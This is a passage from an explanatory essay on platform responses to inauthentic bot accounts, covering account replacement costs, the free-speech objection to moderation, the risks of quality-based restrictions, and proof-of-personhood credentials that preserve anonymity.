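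The table's figures apply only if the operator doesn't replace removed accounts. A new account may cost ten cents, but it starts without the roughly one thousand followers that each inauthentic account has in this example. Removal therefore does more lasting damage to an operator who relies on followers than to one who floods hashtags or replies and can use a new account immediately.

### The free-speech objection

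Some critics have said that moderating abusive accounts, and even researching how to detect bots, is censorship. Truong and colleagues reply that inauthentic accounts can suppress human speech, so it would be contradictory to give them or their controllers unlimited free-speech rights. This argument is strongest where posts compete for a few places, as in search results for a protest hashtag, and weaker in a feed where such accounts supply only a few posts in every 10,000.

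Platforms also have to decide which accounts to restrict. A posting limit that applies to everyone requires no judgement about what people say, but a warning about "low-quality" accounts does, and whoever defines quality could use that power against unpopular opinions. Wrongly removing a person's account suppresses human speech too, so the argument for acting against bots also supports quick appeals and published error rates.

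Proof of personhood doesn't require platforms to judge content, but users must trust the issuer. Adler and colleagues note that anonymity lets people under oppressive regimes speak without fear of retribution, and they designed their proposal to preserve it. A protester may still doubt that a credential from her own government is untraceable. An independent issuer would help only if she could reach one safely and the platform accepted its credentials.
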